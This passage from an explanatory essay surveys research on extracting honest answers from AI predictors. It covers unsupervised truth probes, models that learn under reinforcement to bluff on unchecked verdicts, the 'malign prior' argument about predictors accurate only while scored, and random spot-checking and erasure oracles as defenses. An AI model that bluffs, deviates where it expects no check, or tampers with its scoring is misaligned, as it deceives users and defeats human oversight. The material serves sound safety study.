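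Another approach, unsupervised elicitation, uses no correct labels and looks for a set of answers that fit together. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents one such algorithm, internal coherence maximization. In the version for large datasets, a pretrained model first labels every statement, and the algorithm changes labels that contradict each other. It then divides the statements into groups, trains the model on all groups but one, has it relabel the remaining group, and fixes any new contradictions. After doing this for each group, it starts another round with the new labels. Each label should end up predictable from the rest.

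*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests why methods like this can match training on correct labels. Answers that are jointly likely under a pretrained model have a short description given what the model has learned, so preferring them guards against overfitting. If this explanation is right, the methods could also favor a viewer's verdicts about the vault over the facts, since the verdicts can be just as consistent.

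Truth probes can also be trained without labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives each pair of contradictory statements probabilities adding up to about 1, with neither close to 0.5. Truth has this property, but so does any other clear yes-or-no feature that reverses when the statement is negated.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches on less tidy data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their easy-to-hard probe learned from labeled comparisons of numbers, while the unsupervised methods got only unlabeled examples of the hard task. The unsupervised methods included CCS, a second probe along the direction in which contradictory pairs vary most, and a prompting method that repeatedly gives a model its own earlier labels as examples. They used the prompting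 method instead of internal coherence maximization because earlier work had found that it was about as accurate and needed much less computation. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, without any training as assistants.

The researchers first added features that might be more salient to a model than truth. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a grade-school math problem, and the prompt included a statement that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. In another test, the researchers asked in the prompt whether statements collected by the fact-checking site PolitiFact were factually correct. For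 every method except some ensembles of probes, the labels matched the statements' left or right leaning better than their accuracy. This included the easy-to-hard probe, so correct labels for number comparisons weren't enough to make it classify the statements by accuracy.

The next condition was an imbalanced training set. People who look for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, and without labels they can't balance the two. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands and varied the share of safe ones in the training set. When 99% or 100% were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which didn't use that training set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Imbalance didn't always hurt performance. On the math problems, probes trained without labels did badly when every solution in the training set was correct,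 but to the researchers' surprise, they did about as well as usual, or better, when every solution was incorrect.

Finally, they mixed the math solutions with political value statements that have no objective answer. A good method should give extreme scores to the math solutions and middling scores to the political statements. The researchers measured this by the share of the total variance in scores that came from variation among the math solutions. The share is near 100% if the political scores are all in the middle, and 50% if both sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods ranked the math solutions well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but none reached a share of 60%. This is a serious fault in a predictor, because a user who can't check an answer relies on the stated probability to judge how much to trust it.

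Combining many probes, or combining labeled easy questions with unlabeled hard ones, sometimes helped but didn't reliably solve any of the three problems. The study didn't test weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the model itself. Some failures may come from the artificial data. For example, some methods separated math from politics in the mixed set, which could make them look bad for a reason that might not arise elsewhere.

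### Paying for a claim that nobody checks

Probes are meant to recover an answer that a model may not give. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, instead ask when training makes a model stop giving it. Suppose a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it says "buggy", it can give an input on which the program fails, which anyone can check by running the program, but if it says "correct", no set of tests can prove it right. Training that rewards "correct" at all will therefore also reward some bluffs.

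Their main experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem gives some facts, some rules and a goal, and the model has to say whether the goal follows. It can answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a certificate, which here is a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both the proof and the certificate, but the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that this verdict would behave like an uncheckable one. They could still measure how often it was a bluff. They define honesty as the share of underivable test problems that the model calls underivable.

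An unchecked verdict earns a reward of b, a valid certificate earns r, and the model produces a valid certificate with probability p. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k of n answers to an underivable problem are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts, a bluff earns b and an attempt earns pr on average, so a bluff exceeds the group's expected average by (n − k)(b − pr)/n. Whatever the mix, training favors whichever has the higher expected reward, so the simplest prediction is that the model stays honest when pr/b > 1.

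This leaves out the problems on which "derivable" is the right answer. Training on those also makes the model more likely to say "derivable" elsewhere. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a fuller condition, which is approximate and treats all pairs of problems of the same kind as influencing each other equally. A training step makes the model more honest when

p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (W_o c)/(W_t b).

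- p̃ is the chance of a valid certificate, averaged over the underivable problems, with more weight on those where the model still gives both verdicts.
- κ is the pull toward "derivable" from the derivable problems, relative to the push from the underivable ones.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one, on average, on a derivable problem.
- W_o and W_t measure how undecided the model still is on derivable and underivable problems respectively. Each adds up h(1 − h) over the problems, where h is the probability of answering "underivable".
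- s compares two effects on the verdict for an underivable problem, that of training on a derivable problem and that of training on another underivable one.

κ is large at first, then falls toward zero as the model becomes confident on the derivable problems and W_o shrinks. In runs with a checker and pr/b at 1.07 or 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then rose to between 94% and 98%.

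Training can also change p. A checker rewards only valid certificates, so the model gets better at producing them. To isolate this effect, the researchers compared the checker with a lottery that gave each honest attempt a reward of r with probability equal to the model's initial success rate. The expected reward was the same under both at the start, but the lottery did not reward improvement. The table shows honesty at the end of training for a model with 3 billion parameters and an initial p of 0.77, on problems whose proofs are two levels deep. The runs at 0.95 lasted 160 steps and the others 100.

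| pr/b at the start | Honesty with the checker | Honesty with the lottery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0% in three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68% to 85% in four runs | 0% to 1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

At 0.95, bluffing earns more reward at first, and honest attempts become rarer. But the remaining attempts get better, and p rises to about 0.87. That brings the ratio to about 1.06, so honesty now earns more than bluffing. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the disappearance of honest attempts. If the attempts had disappeared first, the model would have had none left to improve.

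It also explains why a high reward at the start helps. The researchers trained the same model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.0, with the checker in place, then cut r to the level that had given a ratio of 0.95. By then p had reached 0.866, so the same r gave a ratio of 1.06. The model had also settled the derivable problems, so κ no longer made it more likely to bluff. It stayed between 89% and 99% honest for the next 100 steps, whereas models trained at the lower reward from the start had dropped to lows of 6% to 48% before recovering.

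One variant separated the two causes by replacing the checker with the lottery during the generous phase. p stayed at 0.76, and the ratio after the cut was 0.93. Honesty then dropped to 29% before ending at 83%. Settling the derivable problems may have left the model able to recover, but avoiding the drop required the higher success rate.

The benefit was larger on problems with deeper proofs. The high-reward phase, which rewarded only valid certificates on these problems, raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. After the switch to the lower reward, honesty in three runs never fell below 67% and ended between 78% and 82%. In three runs that used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

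A larger reward isn't always better, however. Before this training, two models trained to judge programs called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. After training at a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% correct, because rewarding them for finding bugs also made them report bugs in programs that had none.

The researchers also tested whether bluffing models had lost the ability to distinguish derivable from underivable problems. They trained a probe before the reinforcement learning and applied it unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. It still separated the two kinds of problem with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, so the models contained this information even though their outputs didn't reflect it. At its original cutoff, however, the probe misclassified 55% to 98% of underivable problems as derivable.

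Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with pr/b above 1 collapsed. But the models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the measured thresholds rest on single runs. The schedule that cuts the reward after a high-reward phase was tried from only one high-reward model at each proof depth. The method also requires that an honest answer can come with checkable evidence. It doesn't help with questions such as what would have happened under a different treatment, where neither answer has a certificate.

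### Honesty and calibration on new tasks

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to extend a model's honesty beyond what the available feedback can check by telling the model how good that feedback is. During training, each prompt describes the evaluator. When the model is used, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any in training, in the hope that the model will adapt its answers to that evaluator.

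One test trained a model on political articles, each labeled with one of four slants from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then gave it the label "unbiased". An automated grader rated 64.8% of its paired responses even-handed, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. The original model, before any training on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so labeling the articles reduced the harm from training on them but worked less well than leaving them out.

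The other test used simple addition. A user proposes an answer, and the model accepts or rejects it. The model earns 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for accepting one, depending on the evaluator's suggestibility, which the prompt describes. When the prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Three of the nine runs did not improve. Rejecting a wrong answer already earned more in training whenever the reward for accepting it was below 1 point, so the evaluator with no suggestibility was only slightly different from cases the model had trained on.

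Even when honesty isn't at issue, training gains transfer unevenly between checkable and open-ended tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on ordinary chat with a learned reward model improved math almost as much as training on checked math answers. But rewards from an automatic verifier soon stopped improving open-ended writing, whatever prompts the researchers used.

Calibration has a similar problem. Developers can correct an overconfident model with a "temperature", a number that moves its probabilities closer to 50% when above 1. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the ARC benchmark and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are designed to mislead. The usual correction divides the log-odds by the temperature, so a stated confidence of 90%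 would become about 91% on ARC and 56% on TruthfulQA. A developer who set the temperature on ARC would get badly overconfident answers to questions like TruthfulQA's, and wouldn't find out without a way to check them.

A model may already contain a better estimate of whether its answers are right than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about correctness in models' activations, but along a direction almost unrelated to the one that governs stated confidence. Reading this internal estimate and steering the stated confidence to match it cut calibration error by a factor of 4 to 7. This supports the hope that some failures lie in what the model reports rather than in its internal estimate. It is less clear whether the same method would work on much harder questions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth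 Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes carried over well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whichever prompt the researchers used.

### The limits of stand-in tests

In all these experiments, the experimenters can look up the answer. Mallen and colleagues explain that they have little choice, because in a field where experts really struggle they would have nothing to measure progress against. Clymer and colleagues compare their tests to the wind tunnels engineers use to test aircraft parts. If developers can control how a model generalizes across many small, artificial shifts, they are more likely to be able to control it when the stakes are higher.

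This kind of analogy can't support a stronger conclusion. Engineers know which properties of airflow carry over from a wind tunnel to flight, but nobody has a comparable theory for language models.

Experimenters also use the known answers in ways that a real user couldn't. Canavan and colleagues read activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary math problems. Unsupervised training doesn't determine which end of a probe's scale means "true", so they chose the end that gave the higher AUROC. Both choices need correct labels, and both make the methods look better than they would on questions that nobody can check.

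Testing a method on the checkable questions doesn't make up for this. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were both 100% accurate on conversations with allies that neither had trained on. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080. Someone with only the allies' answers would have had no reason to prefer either probe. Canavan and colleagues call such failures silent. In their example, a method meant to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice could seem adequate until it failed catastrophically.

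Knowledge may also be unusually easy to elicit from the models in these tests. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that researchers have tested elicitation techniques on models that were not built to resist them. Canavan and colleagues likewise exclude models that might deliberately interfere.

Finally, the hidden answers are all facts that people understand, such as whether a sum is right or a program has a bug. Christiano and colleagues worried that the direct translator might become too complicated to learn once a predictor's concepts differ greatly from ours. An experiment whose answers people can look up probably involves concepts people already have, so it tests the translator where translation should be easiest.

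## Predictors that are accurate only while they are scored

In the experiments above, the models that gave wrong answers had mostly learned the wrong target or been rewarded for bluffing. A more troubling possibility is a predictor that is accurate throughout training because accuracy serves some other purpose, and that answers a few chosen questions wrongly where doing so would gain it influence. Until it reached such a question, its record would look just like a faithful predictor's.

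A predictor could become accurate only while it is scored in two ways. One of the hypotheses it weighs might describe agents with their own aims who supply accurate predictions for a while. Or training might produce a network with a goal other than prediction.

### What a good record guarantees

Suppose a predictor keeps a list of hypotheses. Each one gives a probability for every possible run of data, and each starts with a prior weight. The predictor's own probability for the data x is the weighted sum

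M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

If one hypothesis is true and has weight w, the whole sum is at least as large as that hypothesis's term, so M(x) ≥ wP(x), where P(x) is the true probability. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/w).

The left side is the predictor's total logarithmic penalty, measured in bits. It is at most log₂(1/w) bits more than the penalty of someone who knew the truth from the start. If the prior weight w is 1/1000, the excess is at most about 10 bits, however many questions there are. Over a million questions, that averages at most 0.00001 bits per question.

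This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only the total. Suppose the true hypothesis assigns the right answer a probability of 100% on every question. The predictor could use up its 10 bits by assigning the right answer a probability of 99.3% on each of a thousand questions, 50% on each of ten, or 0.1% on just one.

To see how the last case could happen, suppose a rival hypothesis has the other 999/1000 of the weight and has agreed with the true one about every question so far. As in the vault calculation, this agreement leaves the odds between them unchanged. Then somebody asks whether a program is safe to run. The true hypothesis gives "unsafe" a probability of 1 and the rival gives it 0, so the predictor reports 0.1%. If people later observe that the program was unsafe, the predictor takes its whole 10-bit penalty at once, the rival's weight drops to zero, and the predictor makes no more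 mistakes of this kind, but the program may already have done its damage.

If nobody observes the answer, there is no penalty and the weights don't change, so the predictor can make the same mistake on every later uncheckable question. The inequality still holds, but x contains only the observed answers, so it doesn't limit the error in the others.

A known result about prediction has the same limitation. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) notes that a reasoner's predictions can still be good when the data can't distinguish the true hypothesis from others, even though its weights may never settle on the true one. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to predict more of the same data, but it doesn't help with a question on which the surviving hypotheses disagree.

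People still disagree about how useful the bound is. In the comments on Wyeth (2025), *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, one person defended a predictor that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time, arguing that its total error is bounded in the same way. Another replied that a program with goals of its own can easily stay within the bound, because it can wait as long as it likes before making a false prediction. It could also make false predictions about options that people are unlikely to choose, and so are unlikely to check. The calculation above supports the second commenter, because the bound limits how much such a program can reduce scored accuracy but not how much harm its false predictions can do.

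### Short programs with agents inside them

The best-known version of the worry concerns the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, in which each additional bit of length halves a program's weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the classic result that if a computable process generates the data, predictions based on this prior become accurate given enough observations. But they can take a long time to become accurate. If the shortest true program is a million bytes long, its weight is 2 to the power of minus 8 million, and the bound is 8 million bits instead of 10. No computer can calculate the prior exactly, so theorists use it as an idealized model of learning.

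Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the universal prior is "malign". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) gives the argument in more detail, starting with a predictor that has to guess what a person will type next. Many programs give the right answer. One could simulate the person and the room, or the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Another could simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

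The prior ignores running time, so a program that simulates more may well be shorter. The starting conditions of a universe can be simpler to write down than the state of one room. Xu compares this to a version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter of a command ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and call the one command that runs it. Likewise, the shortest program that produces our data might do so by simulating some other universe.

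Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent agents evolve. These agents could work out that their physics is simple, so whatever appears at certain easily described places in their universe has a noticeable weight in the universal prior. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to control what appears at those places. They would look for worlds where somebody is about to use the prior for an important decision, such as which program to write and run next.

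However, their output can influence that decision only if it has matched all the data so far. So they simulate the world the predictor observes and broadcast its data accurately until the decision arrives, then broadcast something else. The predictor gives weight to their continuation because their universe has been one of the simplest explanations of everything it has observed.

A program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that only predicts correctly if the switch is written into the program. Xu argues that the plan to switch adds no length here, because the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the agents arrive at the plan by reasoning.

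### Do the agents cost too many bits?

How much weight the agents get depends on how long their program is compared with one that describes our world directly. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could specify a universe with intelligent life, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The bytes would encode the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that turn on and off), a starting pattern, and a rule for reading off the output.

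The agents also have to select our data from everything else they might broadcast, but they can skip whatever doesn't matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and perhaps one decision in a thousand. That shortens their explanation by 30 to 40 bits, but specifying their universe adds about 128 bits (16 bytes). If the two explanations are otherwise equally long, the agents' explanation is about 90 to 100 bits longer, which would leave them with a negligible share of the prediction. Xu still thinks it quite likely that agents would control a non-trivial share of the prior on an important decision. He argues that one simple universe of interested agents is enough, and that it only has to be simple relative to other programs that predict equally well.

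Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, avoids much of this extra length by supposing that the agents live under the same laws of physics as we do. Both explanations then include the same laws. The direct explanation adds our starting conditions and a pointer to our planet, while the agents' explanation adds their starting conditions and a pointer to one of their simulations. Neither is obviously longer. The agents' pointer may even be shorter, because they simulate only places where somebody makes decisions, whereas the direct explanation has to specify that the data come from a sensor on an inhabited planet rather than, say, the inside of a star.

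Cohen, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, thinks this gets the comparison wrong. If the agents choose at random from some collection of important and exploitable worlds, another hypothesis is that the data come directly from that collection, with no agents involved. That hypothesis should be simpler, and it never deviates. The agents could concentrate on fewer worlds to increase their weight in each, but then ours is less likely to be among them. Cohen adds that specifying the sensor's location is as hard for the agents as for anyone else. He reports that Christiano seemed to accept this point, although the two later struggled to clarify it.

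I don't think Cohen's reply completely settles the matter, because "important and exploitable" may take many bits to define directly but almost no extra bits to specify in a universe where agents evolve.

Wyeth makes the related point that if a short program could specify intelligence directly, pointing at our predictor would be simpler than bringing in a universe of agents. So the argument works only if decision-makers are easier to produce by letting them develop in a universe than to describe directly, and nobody has shown that they are.

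### Anthropic capture

Hubinger and colleagues use "anthropic capture" for the case where a predictor comes to treat its training data as the product of a simulation. Whoever runs a simulation can change it at any point, so the predictor's forecasts may include sudden changes that it predicts the simulators will make. A future AI system with harmful aims could run such simulations to influence the forecasts in this way.

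They describe two ways a predictor could be captured. It might give a high probability to being in a simulation from the start, perhaps because it expects someone to run many of them. Or people might ask it to assume something so unlikely that a simulation becomes the best explanation. Suppose it gives being in a simulation a probability of one in a million, and a user asks it to assume that a fair coin has landed heads 30 times in a row. By chance, this happens about once in a billion tries. If one simulation in a hundred would arrange such a run, the odds are now about 11 to 1 that the predictor is in a simulation.

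Adding details to the request doesn't solve this, since a simulation could include them too. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want a predictor with a fixed physical camera, for which simulated data are irrelevant. They also consider a predictor that takes simulations seriously but refuses to give in to them, as a person might refuse blackmail. They doubt this is possible without training something more like an agent, which they hoped to avoid by using a predictor.

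The universal prior has no fixed camera, but in a review of Xu's post, Vanessa Kosoy argues that the details of the prior matter little. She argues that the problem arises for any reasoner that favors simple explanations, states its hypotheses directly in terms of its own observations, and can work out what kinds of civilization simple universes tend to produce. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the Solomonoff part of the argument can be replaced by something more general.

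Wyeth was a skeptic who partly changed his mind for a similar reason. He had thought there was no attack, because if the universal prior gives weight to simulations, we should too. But the universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical part of the world. It therefore assigns too low a probability to its data coming from a sensor on a machine, which can favor strange explanations that a better-informed reasoner would reject.

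### Is the objective at fault, or the generalization?

AI safety researchers often divide failures into two kinds. In an outer alignment failure, a system does exactly what its objective rewards, and the result is bad. In an inner alignment failure, the objective is fine but the trained system does something else on new cases. Researchers disagree about how to classify a malign prior, and the answer affects what developers should try to fix.

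Lukas Finnveden counts the malignity of the universal prior as an inner failure. He applies his argument that an optimal predictor has no room to deviate. Different universal priors make different predictions, and the one that does best on every case it ever meets can't be malign. But agents inside a malign prior can predict well on all the training and test data and sacrifice accuracy only afterwards, which Finnveden points out is also the standard worry about a neural network with hidden goals. A commenter on his post also classified it as an inner failure, arguing more briefly that the universal prior stops being malign with unlimited data, so the failure comes from learning from limited data.

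Abram Demski replied that "prediction" isn't a well-defined objective. A scoring rule alone doesn't define it, because the expected score also depends on a prior over which cases the predictor will meet and how likely each answer is. We can ask whether optimizing predictions is safe under a particular prior. It may be unsafe under the universal prior, in which case the problem is in the objective itself.

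Demski also considered defining the objective as the average score on the cases the system will actually encounter. This makes Finnveden's claim true but removes none of the difficulty. Demski wrote that "prediction is the whole inner alignment problem": developers don't have those cases and must rely on the system to generalize to them.

Finnveden and Demski agree about what a malign predictor would do, and both accept that a good training record doesn't rule one out. But Demski's objection is stronger for uncheckable questions. Finnveden's argument depends on every deviation making some answer worse. If no observation will ever score an answer, "worse" has no meaning until somebody specifies the correct answer on some basis other than the data.

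### Would a trained network do this?

Nobody can run the universal prior, so the argument matters in practice only if something similar could arise in a system that people can build. Xu reports that Christiano applies roughly the same argument to the implicit prior of neural networks. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that the argument works even for the universal prior. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024), he points out that agents in a computable universe can't compute the universal prior, and so can't work out exactly what they would gain by influencing it. They could instead simulate people who use some practical approximation. But a practical method would favor programs that run quickly, and a program that simulates a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is extremely slow, so the agents couldn't influence that method.

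One commenter answered that steering a process doesn't require reproducing it. If a government consults ten experts, one of them can guess what will make officials trust an expert without simulating the government or the other nine. Nostalgebraist agreed that such a gap between steering and reproducing would make the argument work, but complained that the argument's defenders had assumed the gap without showing it exists. Another commenter thought he was basically right, but would rather call the thought experiment confused than call the argument wrong.

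A preference for fast programs doesn't clearly remove the danger either. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* suggests that a program that reasons abstractly about what simulators would probably do might be both short and fast. A commenter on that post objected that such a program would still have to work out what the simulators would broadcast. It is hard to say who is right until somebody constructs an example.

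Another reply is that malign hypotheses lose accuracy when they deviate, so scoring should weed them out. Wyeth develops this into a counting argument. Agents can single out important moments only if those moments have short descriptions, and there are only so many short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time. Each one that passes normally is evidence against interference. But he concedes that this works slowly and may leave some influence in place for many years. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* adds that a malign hypothesis loses weight only when people observe it diverging, so its designers would make it diverge late. A long period of observation is then no defense, and divergence can't be observed at all on questions without observable answers.

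The other route, a network with its own goal, doesn't need simulated universes. Such a network would predict well during training because training would change it if it predicted poorly. Hubinger and colleagues think this is less likely for predictors than for most other systems. An objective such as "satisfy human preferences" takes a lot of information to specify, so training might more easily produce a network that has some simpler goal and acts as if it had the intended one. Predicting the next piece of text is about as simple as any long-term goal, once a network has a good model of the world.

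Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictive network also needs to represent its camera, and that representing a fixed physical camera takes extra information. A deceptive network could do without a fixed camera, since it can work out at the time which answer would serve its goal. It must still represent that goal, so they expect the outcome to depend largely on whether the goal is simpler than the camera. The simplicity of prediction is therefore a reason for optimism, but a limited one.

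Cohen's reply is more ambitious and is part of a broader case that systems trained to imitate people are safe. Cohen argues that to deceive its trainers, a network would have to believe that its outputs affect a world, that they do so by changing the values in a training program, and that this training will eventually stop. But the training data only record what people did, so the network has never received any evidence that its outputs have effects. Cohen compares every action of a hidden optimizer in a predictor to a move that a game-playing network never tries during training. If that network has a separate output for each move, the connections leading to the untried move's output never change.

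He applies the same reasoning to a network that only selects what to compute next. It may learn to do this well, and may encode a lot of knowledge about computers and people. But its choices have only affected the computation itself, so it has had no practice acting on the outside world and has not needed a model of how to do so.

Cohen also argues that training would remove the deception. The network must contain a part that makes honest predictions, and during training the hidden optimizer only approves that part's output. A constant could do this equally well, so training should replace the optimizer with a constant and put the freed capacity to better use. He acknowledges that the argument gets more complicated if the same connections are used for both honest prediction and the hidden optimizer.

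The point about missing evidence seems strongest for a predictor trained only on records of the world and is weaker for a language model whose training text describes language models and how companies train them. Hubinger and colleagues note that knowing about its own situation could slightly improve a model's predictions, for example of how people selected its data or what AI companies will do. A model could still know that such systems exist without treating its own outputs as actions. However, developers often follow prediction training with reinforcement learning, in which a model's outputs do have consequences. Cohen's argument doesn't cover this stage, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to give models more reason to learn how they fit into the world.

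The debate remains mostly theoretical. Wyeth guessed in 2025 that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because the agents would have to evolve fairly early, command enormous computing power, care about other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who want something different. The closest measurements are of a simpler failure. Bottman and Oblomkov's models bluffed because of the reward, not because of a hidden goal.

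Hubinger and colleagues want to ask predictors what people would do in hypothetical situations. They acknowledge that a model could deceive more easily in this use, because there are no real outcomes to spot-check its answers against.

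## Checking a random sample of predictions

People can spot-check a predictor's answers, but the checks reveal little about the other answers if the predictor can work out which cases people will check. Paul Christiano proposed choosing the cases at random to prevent this. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, he imagines an autonomous system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery and makes too many decisions for anyone to review. Whenever it needs a person's judgment, it flips a coin that comes up heads with a small probability, say 0.001%. If it comes up heads, a person reviews the case, perhaps long after the decision. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

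Because reviews are rare, each one can be thorough. An organization with enough time to review every case for one minute can spend 100 minutes on each check if it checks only 1% of cases. Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the rate to zero. A reviewer who steps in once a century may have forgotten what to do, and most predictors need at least some direct observations of the reviewer's judgments.

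### What the draw guarantees

In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano later restated the idea as ordinary supervised learning with a change in timing. Developers usually label cases, train the system on them and then deploy it, after which it may meet quite different cases. Under counterfactual oversight, the predictor answers first, and an unpredictable draw then determines whether anyone labels the case. Developers add each labeled case to the training data and continue training for as long as people use the predictor.

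The predictor's input contains no information about which answers will be checked, so it can't follow the rule "be accurate only when checked". Its expected error rate is therefore the same on checked and unchecked answers. Christiano concludes that a learner that behaves well on the training data must behave well on the rest.

Scoring only a random sample of answers also leaves the best report unchanged. If people score 1% of answers, reporting 0.9 with a belief of 0.7 still increases the average Brier penalty, but by 0.0004 instead of 0.04.

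Checking a random sample only works if the chance of a check doesn't depend on the answer. Suppose developers check 10% of reported probabilities above 50% and 1% of the others. A predictor whose estimate is 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.021 if it reports 0.7, but only 0.0025 if it reports 0.5, so it does better by understating the probability. Developers who want to check alarming answers more often can fix this by dividing each penalty by the probability that the answer would be checked.

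Random checks also extend the bound on a Bayesian predictor's total error to answers that nobody observes. If people observe each answer with a probability of 1%, whatever the answer is, the expected excess penalty over all answers is 100 times the expected excess penalty over the observed ones. A limit of 10 bits on the observed answers therefore means a limit of 1,000 bits on all of them. Within that limit, the predictor could still give the truth a probability of 0.1% on about 100 answers.

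The guarantee depends on the sample being unpredictable, although Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator. Every case must also have a chance of being selected. If developers label only questions that resolve within 90 days, a predictor can use the date in the question to distinguish cases that might be checked from those that can't be.

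### Scoring answers that nobody has read

Checking a random sample doesn't by itself stop a predictor from influencing the outcomes it predicts. If people read and act on the predictions that get checked, their actions can affect the outcomes, and training then rewards self-fulfilling predictions. In Christiano's scheme, this could happen if a reviewer sees the system's answer, or its consequences, before giving a judgment.

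In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) designed a system to remove this incentive. They use "oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. With a small probability, an "erasure" hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.

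F is the quantity being predicted, such as a company's profit, and E is the event that the oracle's answer is erased before anyone reads it. The oracle earns a reward only when E happens, so its best answer is the expected value of F given E. An erased answer can't affect F, so the oracle predicts what F would be if nobody read its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with 26 fictional companies and a small neural network. If nobody read the prediction, each company earned a baseline profit between 0 and 25. If people read it, the company's profit became 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the prediction. For a company with a baseline of 6, the trained oracle predicts 6, and the profit becomes 7.8 once people read the prediction. A predictor trained on published outcomes would settle on 10.5 for the same company, since publishing 10.5 produces a profit of 10.5. During training, the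 oracle's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

The oracle's prediction is therefore wrong about what happens after publication, but publishing it creates no reward for manipulation. People sometimes want a prediction to turn out wrong, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that those who ask about future risks hope to prevent them. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but accuracy depends on how well the system models that world.

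Wei Dai argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle and counterfactual oversight are the same learning scheme. An erasure means that the draw has selected the case for training. The scheme combines supervised training, continued learning, random selection, and labels that the oracle's answer has not influenced. Labelers may see the question but not the answer. Under that condition, Christiano's reviewers and Armstrong and O'Rourke's automatic system do the same job.

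Other predictors can undo the protection. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that separate groups could cause the same problem without intending to. Suppose two firms publish stock forecasts and each independently erases 1% of its own. In 99% of the first firm's erasures, the second firm's forecast is still public. The two oracles could then learn from each other's effects on the market, unless the firms use the same random draw to decide when to erase.

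Alex Turner objected that an oracle might tamper with the physical machine that computes the penalty. Dai came to agree that this was a harder problem than he had thought. Training could produce a system that tries to match the outcome or one that tries to make the recorded penalty small, and the two behave identically as long as neither tampers with the machine.

### How many answers to check

Suppose people check each of 10,000 answers with 1% probability. If the predictor gets 500 of them (5%) wrong, the chance that no wrong answer is checked is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If it gets only ten chosen cases wrong, that chance is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

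If each answer is checked with probability c, then k wrong answers all go unchecked with probability (1 − c)ᵏ. To keep that probability at or below d, c must be at least 1 − d^(1/k). The table uses d = 5%.

| Wrong answers among 10,000 | Chance that all escape at a 1% rate | Rate needed for a 95% chance of catching one | Expected number of checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 60 |
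| 100 | 37% | 3.0% | 295 |
| 10 | 90% | 26% | 2,589 |
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 9,500 |

The total number of answers doesn't appear in the formula. If people check 1% of the answers, they are just as likely to miss all ten wrong answers among ten million as among 10,000, although the larger set requires a thousand times as many checks.

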